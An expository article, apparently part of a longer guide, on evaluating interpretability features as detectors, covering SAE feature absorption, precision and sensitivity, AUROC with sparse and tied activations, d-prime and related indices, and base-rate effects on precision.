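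They reproduced it with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. The researchers then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only alongside another that was present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature then stopped activating when the rarer one was present. Its sensitivity fell to 20 out of 25, or 80%, but its precision was still 100%, so reading its activating examples would not have revealed the problem.

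In Gemma, latent 1085 appears to carry the missing information. Removing it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. Removing it no longer had a significant effect after the researchers stripped out its "starts with S" component.

Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, which divides one concept between several latents that are easy to describe. For example, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a lower-case "l" and a capital "L". Each has poor sensitivity for "starts with L", but a researcher can fix that by changing the labels or combining the two. The exceptions that absorption creates have no such simple description. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that is on for 95% of tokens beginning with S and off for an arbitrary 5%. A test with ten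 look-alike texts could miss those exceptions, since a latent with 95% sensitivity would pass all ten about 60% of the time.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they examined, and more often in wider SAEs and in those with fewer latents active per token. This matches both trends that Tian and colleagues found later. SAEs with few active latents also tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low sensitivity, while those with many active latents tended to have first-letter latents with low precision and high sensitivity. Choosing how many latents are active when training an SAE therefore has much the same effect as moving a threshold.

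Absorption probably explains only part of the shortfall. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák repeated the first-letter test on other SAEs for the same model and found absorption rates from 1% to 13%. For word capitalisation, the two standard metrics gave conflicting results on whether absorption occurred at all. Chanin and colleagues think their metric undercounts absorption because it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent is weakly active. *C2R* (2026) reports a training method that significantly reduces absorption without making reconstruction worse.

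### "Specificity" and weak activations

Absorption does not reduce precision, which Templeton and colleagues measured and called specificity. They took about 1,000 activations for each of their four showcased latents and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the label fitted the text, from 0 (irrelevant throughout) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the activating text). They then plotted the ratings against activation strength. Ratings were consistently high for strong activations and fell as activations weakened.

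The plots show precision within each band of activation strength. Precision above a cutoff differs because it also depends on how many activations fall in each band. The plots cannot show specificity in the medical sense, because every text in this exercise activated the latent.

The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticizes the label of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, comparing it to calling water "the drowning liquid". Most activations are weak, and the post estimates by eye, from the published graph, that the label fits fewer than 10% of the latent's activations. Claude 3 Opus judged the bridge irrelevant to a typical text where the latent is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already found that interpretability scores were significantly lower on randomly chosen activations than when the test included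 the strongest ones.

Templeton and colleagues anticipated the objection. They expect very weak activations to mean little, and note that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. Setting small activations to zero can improve precision without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) similarly holds that a small activation probably means the latent has not detected anything, and recommends a minimum activation when evaluating latents. Templeton and colleagues also suggest that some weak activations reflect related ideas or low confidence. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge latent seems to activate weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

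This is a reasonable defence of the latents, but it amounts to choosing a threshold, and that choice has a drawback. Suppose a latent activates 1,000 times in a million tokens. Of these activations, 900 are weak and 10% of them fit the label, 90 are moderate and 60% fit, and 10 are strong and all fit.

| Activations counted as "on" | Number | Number that fit the label | Precision | Share of fitting activations kept |
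|---|---|---|---|---|
| All above zero | 1,000 | 154 | 15% | 100% |
| Moderate and strong | 100 | 64 | 64% | 42% |
| Strong only | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6% |

Counting only strong activations makes the label perfectly accurate but discards 94% of the cases in which the latent was right. Sensitivity would be even lower than the remaining 6%, because the table leaves out texts that contain the concept but don't activate the latent. Specificity in the medical sense would be above 99.9% in every row, since even the first row has only 846 false positives among nearly a million tokens. This measure is almost always high for a latent that rarely activates, so it isn't very informative.

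The blog post applies the same reasoning to the "code error" latent from Claude 3 Sonnet. An alarm that goes off whenever this latent is active would produce too many false positives, and one with a higher cutoff would miss real errors.

Precision and sensitivity also have to be measured at the same cutoff. Templeton and colleagues emphasise precision at high activations, whereas Anthropic's later test of sensitivity counted any activation above zero, so the two results together don't describe a latent's performance at any single threshold. If only strong activations count, the brain sciences latent missed at least as many relevant passages as Anthropic reported, and probably more. The blog post suggests finding every occurrence of the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" in a large body of text and plotting the corresponding latent's activation on each one. The plot would show what share of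 these easy positives lies above any given cutoff.

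## The ROC curve and the threshold built into sparse features

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how often a latent's activation exceeds each cutoff on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, which is its sensitivity, and how often it does so on unrelated text. Plotting the latent's activation only on mentions of the bridge would show just the sensitivity.

### Building a curve from ten activations

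In the earlier example of ten activations, suppose the inputs with activations of 1, 3, 6, 8 and 20 contain the concept and the other five do not. With the cutoff above 20, the feature is on for none of the inputs. Lowering the cutoff past one activation at a time gives the points of the curve.

| Activation passed | Concept present? | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
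| 8 | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| 6 | Yes | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | No | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | Yes | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | No | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| 0.4 | No | 100% | 60% |
| 0.2 | No | 100% | 80% |
| 0 | No | 100% | 100% |

The curve moves up by a fifth when the cutoff passes a positive and right by a fifth when it passes a negative. A perfect feature's curve would run up the left edge and then along the top. The curve of a feature unrelated to the concept would stay near the diagonal.

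Each negative moves the curve one step to the right, adding a column one fifth wide to the area under it. The column's height is the share of positives with higher activations than that negative. The five heights are 60%, 80%, 100%, 100% and 100%, and their average, 0.88, is the AUROC. AUROC is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative. Here the positive is higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, which is also 0.88.

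The AUROC depends only on the order of the activations. If they all doubled, or if the 20 became 2,000, it would still be 0.88. Researchers can therefore use it to compare features with very different scales, but it doesn't measure how far apart the two groups' activations are.

When a positive and a negative have the same activation, the cutoff passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally. The tied pair therefore adds half the area it would have added if the positive had the higher activation.

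Mishandling ties can ruin an analysis. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, looked for SAE latents that distinguish the two readings of ambiguous pictures such as the duck-rabbit, using control images that clearly show one reading or the other. More than 99% of the SAE's outputs were zero. Agate's first program left tied values in their original order, and all the images of one kind came first in the data, so every zero from the second kind ranked above every zero from the first. A latent that was zero on every image would get an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5, and so look like a perfect detector of the second kind. For each of six groups of pictures, the error produced between about 9,600 and 14,600 such false detectors among the SAE's 65,536 latents. They disappeared once Agate gave tied values the average of the ranks they occupied, which is equivalent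 to counting ties as half.

### How an SAE decides what becomes zero

SAEs produce these zeros by design. For each latent, the SAE computes a pre-activation, w·x + b, and then applies an activation function that sets some pre-activations to zero. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues use ReLU, which sets negative pre-activations to zero, and a training penalty on activation controls how many latents stay on. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ, learned in training. Pre-activations above θ pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero.

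TopK keeps the k highest pre-activations on each input and zeroes the rest. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists 32, 64 and 128 as typical values of k, and notes that TopK needs no activation penalty and so avoids the shrinkage that such a penalty causes. BatchTopK keeps the b × k highest pre-activations across a batch of b inputs, so one input can have more active latents than another. After training, researchers usually replace this rule with a single threshold for all latents and inputs, which seems to do little harm to reconstruction. When *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) compared a constant threshold with a fixed k in several kinds of SAE, the largest change was a fall in variance explained from 85.8% to 85.1%.

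Under TopK, whether a latent is on depends on the pre-activations of the other latents. Suppose a "bridge" latent has a pre-activation of 3 on two passages, and k is 32. In the first passage, the 32nd-highest pre-activation is 2.5, so the latent is on. The second passage also touches on many other subjects, and its 32nd-highest pre-activation is 3.2, so the latent is off even though the evidence for the bridge is just as strong. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the latent would be on for both passages or off for both.

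Huang and colleagues found in paraphrase tests that latents near this cutoff drop out most often. A latent's margin above the cutoff predicted dropping out with an AUROC of 0.73 in one layer of GPT-2 and between 0.75 and 0.85 in six others. Raising k narrowed the gap at the cutoff. The last latent included and the first one excluded differed by less than 0.01 on 10% of inputs at k = 32 and on 54% at k = 128. Competition between latents does not explain every dropout. At high k the lowest of the k pre-activations is often negative, and these SAEs apply ReLU after TopK, so a latent can be set to zero while still in the top k. But training the SAE to keep active latents ranked above their closest competing latents on paraphrases raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points.

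An ROC curve depends on how a feature ranks inputs. ReLU and JumpReLU never reverse the order of two inputs and only create ties at zero. TopK can reverse the order. For example, a positive input with a pre-activation of 3 can be set to zero while a negative input with a pre-activation of 2 stays nonzero.

### AUROC when most activations are zero

Suppose a feature is active on a share s of positives and a share f of negatives, and its AUROC among active inputs alone is A. If we draw one positive and one negative at random, there are four possibilities.

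| Feature is on for | Probability | Chance that the positive is higher, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| Both | s·f | A |
| The positive only | s(1 − f) | 1 |
| The negative only | (1 − s)f | 0 |
| Neither | (1 − s)(1 − f) | ½ |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives

AUROC = s·f·A + s(1 − f) + ½(1 − s)(1 − f).

If a researcher records only "on" or "off", any two active inputs are tied, so A is ½ and the formula reduces to (1 + s − f)/2. The earlier feature was on for 60% of both sets but always more active on positives, so s and f are 0.6 and A is 1. Its AUROC is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.68, but recording only "on" or "off" lowers it to 0.50.

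The separation score that Ferrando and colleagues used to find "known entity" latents is s − f, so it contains the same information as the on/off AUROC. One of the two latents compared earlier is on for 95% of known entities and 35% of unknown ones, and the other for 60% and 0%, so both have an on/off AUROC of 0.80. Computing the AUROC from the full activations can distinguish them. It stays at 0.80 for the 60/0 latent, because that latent is never on for unknown entities and A has no effect. For the 95/35 latent it could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.97, depending on how well the activations rank known entities above unknown ones when the latent is on.

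The formula also limits a latent's AUROC to at most (1 + s)/2, even if the latent is never on for a negative. A latent that is on for 10% of positives and no negatives therefore scores 0.55, barely above chance, although every example that turns it on is a positive. The low score correctly shows that this precise but narrow latent is a poor detector of the broad concept in its label, but it doesn't show that the latent carries no information.

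On the ROC curve, all the zeros appear as one straight line. As the cutoff falls, the curve reaches the point where the false positive rate is f and sensitivity is s. Lowering the cutoff further counts every remaining input as "on", so the curve runs straight from that point to the top right corner. No cutoff gives the points in between. Suppose s is 60% and f is 1%. The only way to get 80% sensitivity from this latent's activations is to count a random half of the zeros as "on", which raises the false positive rate to 50.5%.

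### Ranking the zeros by pre-activation

Scoring pre-activations can replace this straight line with a real curve, because pre-activations differ even where activations are all zero. Suppose the ten activations in the first table were pre-activations, and a JumpReLU SAE set every value of 1 or less to zero. The AUROC would be 0.88 for the pre-activations but 0.82 for the resulting activations, because the positive at 1 would tie with three negatives it had outranked.

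The drawback is that the SAE does not output its pre-activations. Anyone who uses the SAE's output to monitor a model or trace its computation will see a zero for any input below the cutoff, however close it came. The AUROC of the pre-activations scores w as a linear probe. A high score shows that the direction is informative, even if the latent built on it misses most positives. It makes sense to report both numbers, since a large gap between them suggests that the cutoff is the problem.

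That comparison would help interpret a result from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which trained SAEs on artificial data made from 16,384 known features and counted a latent as on whenever its activation was above zero. The best type of SAE had an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels on the same data reached 0.97. Because each latent was scored only at its built-in cutoff, the gap could come from directions that rank inputs badly or from cutoffs in the wrong place.

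Pre-activations also cannot undo the cutoff's effect on training. Whichever activation function they use, researchers have to choose roughly how many latents will be active on an average input, a number called L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that training with the wrong L0 produces incorrect latents, whereas many papers treat L0 as a free choice between simpler explanations at lower values and better reconstruction at higher ones.

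One test of this used artificial data with 50 known features, about 11 of them present in an average input. A BatchTopK SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 correctly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features together, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together.

The training objective causes this mixing. An SAE that can use only five latents cannot represent eleven features separately, so it reconstructs the input better if each latent includes a little of whatever usually occurs with its main feature. The SAE with mixed latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the correct directions and the same limit of five. Latents also acquire negative amounts of features that rarely occur with their main feature. The paper's example is a "French poetry" latent that contains some negative "Harry Potter". The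 pre-activation of such a latent would fall whenever Harry Potter came up, which changes how it ranks inputs and can change its AUROC.

Correcting L0 late in training did not fully solve the problem. An SAE whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 still ended with many wrong latents, whereas one whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the right ones.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the researchers found that small sets of latents did best on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks when L0 was around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The benchmark results are weaker evidence than the results from artificial data, because latents can be useful for classification without matching the model's own concepts. The researchers also used a measure of how much the latents' directions overlap, but it is better for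 ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than for finding the best one. Still, many published latents are probably mixtures to some degree.

### AUROC for single neurons

Two 2026 studies use AUROC to label individual neurons. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how protein language models, which predict missing amino acids instead of words, recognise that a stretch of protein repeats an earlier one. They identified 3,394 neurons in the model ESM-3 that matter consistently for this task. For each neuron, they computed an AUROC for every concept on a list that included the 20 amino acids, groups of chemically similar ones, and being inside a repeat. They then labelled the neuron with the concept that had the highest AUROC. Most labels were single amino acids, and neurons labelled as detecting repeats appeared mainly in the middle and later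 layers. Many of these repeat neurons pushed the model away from the correct answer, so this is another case where knowing what a feature detects is not enough to predict its effect on the model's output.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons that respond to the last digit of the sum. They ranked problems by a neuron's attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributed to the model's output, instead of by its activation. Their AUROC therefore measures when a neuron contributes to the answer, which is different from measuring what it detects. For every digit they found a neuron with an AUROC above 0.93, and the best one, for sums ending in 1, reached 0.999. The neuron for 7 had been automatically described as a detector of years in texts about history and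 US presidents.

Arora and colleagues define AUROC as the probability that a positive scores strictly higher than a negative, with no term for ties. Under this definition, a neuron that is zero on nearly every problem would score close to 0, and they count scores near 0 as informative because reversing the neuron's sign would make it a good classifier. Their code probably handles ties correctly, since most of the neurons they list have high scores. But anyone who copied the published formula would reproduce something like Agate's error.

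Both studies avoid a cutoff on activations but then apply one to the AUROC. Pomerants and colleagues keep only neurons at 0.75 or above in some later analyses, and Arora and colleagues list those at 0.8 or above, or 0.2 or below. For SAE latents, Agate requires at least 0.85, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) requires at least 0.6 along with two other conditions. A latent with many zeros can have an AUROC of at most (1 + s)/2, where s is its sensitivity, the share of positives on which it is on. It must therefore be on for at least 70% of positives to reach 0.85 and at least 20% to reach 0.6.

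A cutoff on AUROC is an improvement because it does not depend on a neuron's scale, but the number of neurons that pass still depends on where the cutoff is set. Pomerants and colleagues report that ESM-3 has several neurons for amino acids that disrupt a common spiral structure in proteins, and that a related model, ESM-C, has none. They count only neurons with an AUROC of 0.75 or above, so ESM-C could have several at 0.74. They also plot the scores of all the neurons they studied in ESM-3, which is the best protection against this problem.

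Arora and colleagues instead checked how well neurons scored on concepts that the model has little reason to represent. They repeated the search using the sum's remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. For 3, 7 and 9, no neuron had an AUROC far outside 0.4 to 0.6. A standard of 0.8 therefore seems demanding for this task, but this result is little evidence of what would be demanding for other tasks. Picking the best of many neurons or labels also inflates its score, so the one picked needs to be tested on new data.

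### Objections to a single area

One objection to AUROC is that two curves can cross and still have the same area. With on/off values, the 95/35 and 60/0 latents both score 0.80, but they suit different jobs. The 95/35 latent is better when a person will check everything the latent flags and misses are harmful. The 60/0 latent is the only reasonable choice for an automatic monitor that false alarms would make unusable. Their curves cross at a false positive rate of about 26%, which AUROC doesn't show.

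AUROC also averages sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, most of which no one would accept. A safety monitor that flagged half of all harmless requests would be useless, yet half of the range being averaged is above that rate. Sparse features make this worse. The latent that is on for 60% of positives and 1% of negatives has an AUROC of at most 0.798, and 0.792 of that is area under the final straight line, where no cutoff exists.

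The statistician David Hand made a deeper objection in 2009. Suppose each user of a detector picks the cutoff that minimises their own losses, given how bad a false alarm is for them compared with a miss. Hand showed that AUROC amounts to averaging these losses over a population of users who differ in that comparison, and that the population depends on the detector being scored. The 60/0 and 95/35 latents have equal scores, but the scores average over different users. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the 60/0 latent's score gives 70% of the weight to users for whom a false alarm is 0.4 times as bad as a miss, and the rest to users who care only about false alarms. The 95/35 latent's score gives 65% of the weight to users for whom a false alarm is 2.7 times as bad as a miss, and the rest to users for whom it is a thirteenth as bad. Hand proposed fixing one population of users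 in advance and using it for every detector.

This is a strong argument against using AUROC to choose a detector for practical use. It is a weaker argument against using AUROC to show that a feature detects something, because AUROC measures the chance that a random positive outranks a random negative, which doesn't depend on how much each kind of error matters. AUROC becomes misleading when people treat it as a measure of how well a monitor would work.

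Other measures suit that purpose better and still avoid a cutoff in units of activation. Partial area is the area under the curve up to a maximum acceptable false positive rate, such as 5%. Dividing it by that maximum gives the average sensitivity within the range, which is 0.61 for the 60/0 latent and 0.07 for the 95/35 latent, so the two no longer tie. However, partial area still counts points on straight lines that no cutoff can reach, and the 95/35 latent's 0.07 comes entirely from such points.

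Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate avoids this if researchers count only cutoffs that exist. At a maximum of 1%, the 60/0 latent has a sensitivity of 60%, while the 95/35 latent has a sensitivity of zero unless its activation strengths allow a stricter cutoff. Someone still has to choose the 1%, but a reader can judge whether that many false alarms is tolerable without knowing the feature's scale. Estimating sensitivity this way also takes many negatives. With 100 negatives, a 1% false positive rate means a single false alarm, so one unusual input can change the result, whereas with 10,000 the cutoff depends on the 100 negatives with the highest activations.

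## d-prime and other distances between activation distributions

Averages and standard deviations use every activation, not just the highest ones on negatives, so a few hundred inputs are often enough to estimate them. The index d-prime, written d′, is the distance between the average activations on positives and negatives, in standard deviations:

d′ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations in the two sets, and σ is the standard deviation of the activations, which is assumed to be the same in both.

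### Working back from two rates

Psychologists usually cannot use this formula, because nobody can read off how strongly a person remembers a face. They see only "yes" and "no" answers, so they work back from the hit rate (sensitivity) and the false alarm rate (the false positive rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal distribution, or bell curve. For example, 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its mean, so z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to each rate gives the distance from the cutoff to the mean of one set, and subtracting one distance from the other gives the distance between the means.

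If a feature is on for 84% of positives and 16% of negatives, d′ is 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2. When activations in both sets follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. The √2 appears because the difference between a random positive and a random negative has a standard deviation √2 times that of either activation. Here the AUROC is Φ(1.41), or 0.92.

The criterion c gives the position of the cutoff. It equals −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], which is the distance from the midpoint between the two means to the cutoff, in standard deviations. A positive c means a strict cutoff. In the example c is 0. Lowering the cutoff by one standard deviation turns the feature on for 98% of positives and 50% of negatives, which leaves d′ at 2 and changes c to −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some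 authors omit the minus sign. Wixted's printed formula omits it and would give +1 for the participant with rates of 98% and 50%, although his text gives −1.

Keeping the two numbers apart prevents a common mistake. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a stricter criterion, not a weaker ability to spot faults. A feature could change in the same way. If further training lowered all its activations by one standard deviation, its rates at the old cutoff would fall from 84% and 16% to 50% and 2%. The separation score that Ferrando and colleagues used would drop from 0.68 to 0.48, but d′ would still be 2. (Psychologists often call d′ itself "sensitivity", which invites confusion with the hit rate.)

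### When the spreads differ

A d′ computed from one pair of rates is independent of the cutoff only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. It would change with the cutoff if, for example, activations were normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on negatives, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 on positives.

| Cutoff | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | AUROC that d′ implies |
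|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |

All three rows describe the same feature, whose true AUROC is 0.81. Someone who saw only the last row would overrate the feature considerably, and someone who saw all three might conclude that a stricter cutoff makes it discriminate better. *Unequal Variance*, an interactive tutorial from decidables, demonstrates this spurious correlation between d′ and c.

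The index d_a handles unequal spreads by dividing by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

d_a = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

This gives 2/1.58, or 1.26, and Φ(1.26/√2) is the correct 0.81. For normal distributions, then, d_a is the AUROC on another scale.

Unequal spreads are common. In *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, Swets (1986) examined ROC curves from perception, memory, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis. Plotted as z(hit rate) against z(false alarm rate), these curves are nearly straight lines, with a slope equal to the negatives' standard deviation divided by the positives'. Equal spreads would give a slope of 1, but most slopes were between 0.7 and 1.0, and a few were as low as 0.5, the slope in the table above. On one of Swets's example curves, d′ ranges from about 1.3 to about 2.7 depending on the cutoff. He recommended measuring the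 area under the whole curve. Interpretability researchers can record every activation, so they have less reason than psychologists to rely on one cutoff.

Even d_a can understate how much information a feature carries. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) points out that it is zero whenever the means are equal, even if a difference in spread would help tell the sets apart. In the example above, positives are spread so widely that an activation below about −2.6 is more likely to come from a positive than from a negative. A rule that used both this lower limit and an upper one would be as accurate as an equal-variance feature with a d′ of 1.5. This extra information doesn't support a claim that the feature is *higher* when the concept is present, so d_a is the appropriate measure for that claim.

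### Why d-prime fails on sparse features

Suppose an SAE latent has an activation of 100 on 5% of positives and zero on everything else. Its mean is 5 on positives and 0 on negatives, and its standard deviations are 21.8 and 0, so d_a is 0.32. The formula that assumes normal distributions converts this to an AUROC of 0.59. The actual AUROC is only 0.525, even though the latent fires only on positives.

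Computing d′ from the rates is worse, because the false alarm rate is 0 and z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common repair, which replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of negatives. d′ is then 0.93 with 100 negatives, 1.65 with 1,000, and 2.77 with 100,000. The last value implies an AUROC of 0.98. d′ keeps rising as the number of negatives grows, although the latent still misses 95% of positives.

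Wixted says that frequent rates of 0 or 1 point to a badly designed experiment, such as one that is too easy or too short, but they are normal for an SAE latent. Swets's argument for bell curves also depends on his finding that detectors with any hits have some false alarms too. The latent above is an exception. Its ROC curve starts 5% of the way up the left edge and runs straight to the top right corner. The "high-threshold" model of perception predicts a curve like this. In that model, a signal either registers or does not, and any further "yes" answers are guesses. Swets rejected the model because curves from real observers bend. Sparse latents can behave much as it predicts, so the evidence that favours d′ for human observers doesn't apply to them.

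d′ is better suited to features that take many different values on both sets. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of many numbers, and such sums often look roughly normal. An SAE latent's pre-activations may do so too, for the same reason. Neurons that are active on most inputs are a less certain case, because many activation functions squeeze negative values towards zero and leave a lopsided distribution. The choice of negatives can also spoil the fit, as when a set mixes ordinary requests with ones that only sound harmful and the scores form two humps. A histogram of each set will usually expose these problems.

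When its assumptions hold, d′ is more useful than AUROC for comparing very good detectors. AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same, but they correspond to d′ values of 3.3 and 4.4.

### Cohen's d and the raw difference

Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, also divides the difference in means by a shared standard deviation. Its usual formula weights each set's variance roughly by the number of inputs in the set, so it equals d_a when the sets are the same size but can differ a great deal when they aren't. If the sparse latent above were tested on 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, the negatives' variance of zero would get most of the weight, and Cohen's d would be 2.3 instead of 0.32. Anyone who reports Cohen's d should therefore also report the size of each set.

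*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses Cohen's d to rank latents. For each text, the researchers took a latent's highest activation on any token, then compared texts with and without reasoning. The top 100 latents had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and data. If the activations were normally distributed, these values would correspond to AUROCs of only about 0.68 to 0.77. The researchers also computed AUROCs and activation rates, with consistent results, so the ranking does not seem to be an artefact of using Cohen's d.

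They then inserted words that strongly activate a latent into other text, and called the latent "token-driven" if Cohen's d between the altered and unaltered texts was at least 0.8, conventionally a large effect. A sparse latent can easily meet this standard. If it is inactive on the unaltered texts, and the words activate it at a constant strength in 24% of the altered ones, d is already 0.8. A latent can therefore be called token-driven even if the words usually fail to activate it.

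Some researchers leave out the standard deviation. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) describes selecting the latents with the largest absolute difference in average activation between two classes. This favours latents with large activations. Suppose one latent averages 52 on positives and 50 on negatives, with a standard deviation of 20, and another averages 1.5 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The raw difference ranks the first latent higher, but if the activations were normally distributed, its AUROC would be 0.53 and the second latent's would be 0.92.

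Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different problem with outliers, because an unusually high activation on a positive example can lower the result. The ten activations used earlier to build an ROC curve have a raw difference in means of 6.3 and a Cohen's d of 1.16. Raising the highest positive from 20 to 2,000 would leave the AUROC unchanged and increase the raw difference to 402, but Cohen's d would fall to 0.64 because the standard deviation would grow by a larger factor than the difference in means.

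A scoring rule called SDCV, which *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses as a baseline, divides the absolute difference by the sum of the two variances. It looks like Cohen's d but does not remove the scale, since a variance is in squared units. The sparse latent scores 0.01 when its activation is 100 and 1.05 when it is 1. SDCV therefore favours latents with small activations, the reverse of the bias in the raw difference. (Class-conditional mean selectivity avoids both biases by dividing by the sum of the means.)

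The other baseline in that paper builds a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour, from the latents with the largest raw differences. Scale is more clearly useful there, because the vector has to specify how much of each latent to add. But Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that differences in means and similar scores do not in general determine an intervention's effect.

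Other measures compare whole distributions, as the overlap coefficient does. *LatentDiff* (2026), a method for finding concepts that are more common in one set of images than in another, ranks SAE latents by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much information one activation gives about which set it came from. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The sparse latent scores 0.025, whether its activation is 100 or 1. The divergence does not show which set activates a latent more, so LatentDiff uses the sign of the difference in means. That works well for a latent that is on more often in one set, but if the distributions differ mainly in spread, the sign may be mostly noise.

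### Selective neurons in the brain

Many neuroscientists use d′ to decide whether a brain cell is selective for faces. *Network dynamics of human face perception* (2017) compared each electrode's response to faces with its average response to three other categories. The researchers shuffled the category labels 10,000 times and recomputed d′ after each shuffle to learn how large it could become by chance. *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* (2019) computed d′ between the face that each recording site responded to most and the one it responded to least. Picking the extremes makes d′ positive even for pure noise, so a comparison with shuffled labels is essential. All these formulas average the two variances, so the index is d_a, although it is called d′.

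Many studies then put a cutoff on d′ itself. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a d′ of at least 0.2 for faces in 54.5% of 310 cells in one face-processing area of the macaque brain. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (Sharma, Vinken and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "face units" only for those with a d′ above 1. If the responses were normally distributed, a cell with a d′ of 0.2 would respond more to a random face than to a random object 56% of the time, and one with a d′ of 1 would do so 76% of the time.

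The difference in sample size probably justifies part of this gap. Shi and colleagues showed 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects, so a d′ of 0.2 is about five standard errors from zero. Sharma and colleagues measured face selectivity with 40 of each, so an unselective cell could easily reach 0.2 by chance. Even so, the two counts of face cells are not comparable.

Sharma and colleagues also report a relationship that a cutoff would have hidden. They measured d′ for objects in which people see illusory faces, against similar objects in which they do not. Face units averaged 0.30 in one brain region and 0.53 in another, well below the cutoff of 1. Across all units, however, the correlations between d′ for real faces and d′ for illusory ones were 0.70 and 0.61. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (2025) avoids this problem by selecting neurons in another way and using d′ only to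 grade them.

### FlipAct and the decision to act

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same distinction to a language model's behaviour instead of its internal features. On a benchmark that tests when a model should call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini discriminate about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But they have opposite criteria, with Gemma rarely calling the tool even when it should and Phi calling it on most examples.

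The value of c on such a benchmark depends on which examples it contains, so Dong and colleagues built FlipAct, a test with a fixed scale. One question is whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one, and a rule computes a score for how much the action would help. The slope of a model's "yes" rate against this score replaces d′, and the score at which the rate crosses one half replaces c. With step-by-step reasoning off, 21 of 44 open models had a well-determined criterion, and 18 of those were biased against acting. Steering moved the criterion without a significant change in discrimination.

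The fitted curve is an idealisation here too. The models' answers depended on whether an action would help but hardly at all on how much, and a simple step function predicted them as well as the curve did. In 9 of the 21 models, the "yes" rate never reached one half, so their criterion is extrapolated beyond the data. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only the criterion's sign and rank.

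## Base rates and the precision-recall curve

AUROC and d_a come out the same whether half of all inputs contain the concept or only one in ten thousand does, as long as the positives and negatives are of the same kinds. Precision can change enormously. Suppose a feature has sensitivity s and false positive rate f, and the base rate is π. Of N inputs, πN contain the concept, and the feature is on for πsN of them. The other (1 − π)N do not, and the feature is on for (1 − π)fN of those. Precision is the first "on" count divided by the total of both:

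precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

For a feature with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, this gives:

| Base rate | Correctly on, per million inputs | Wrongly on, per million inputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

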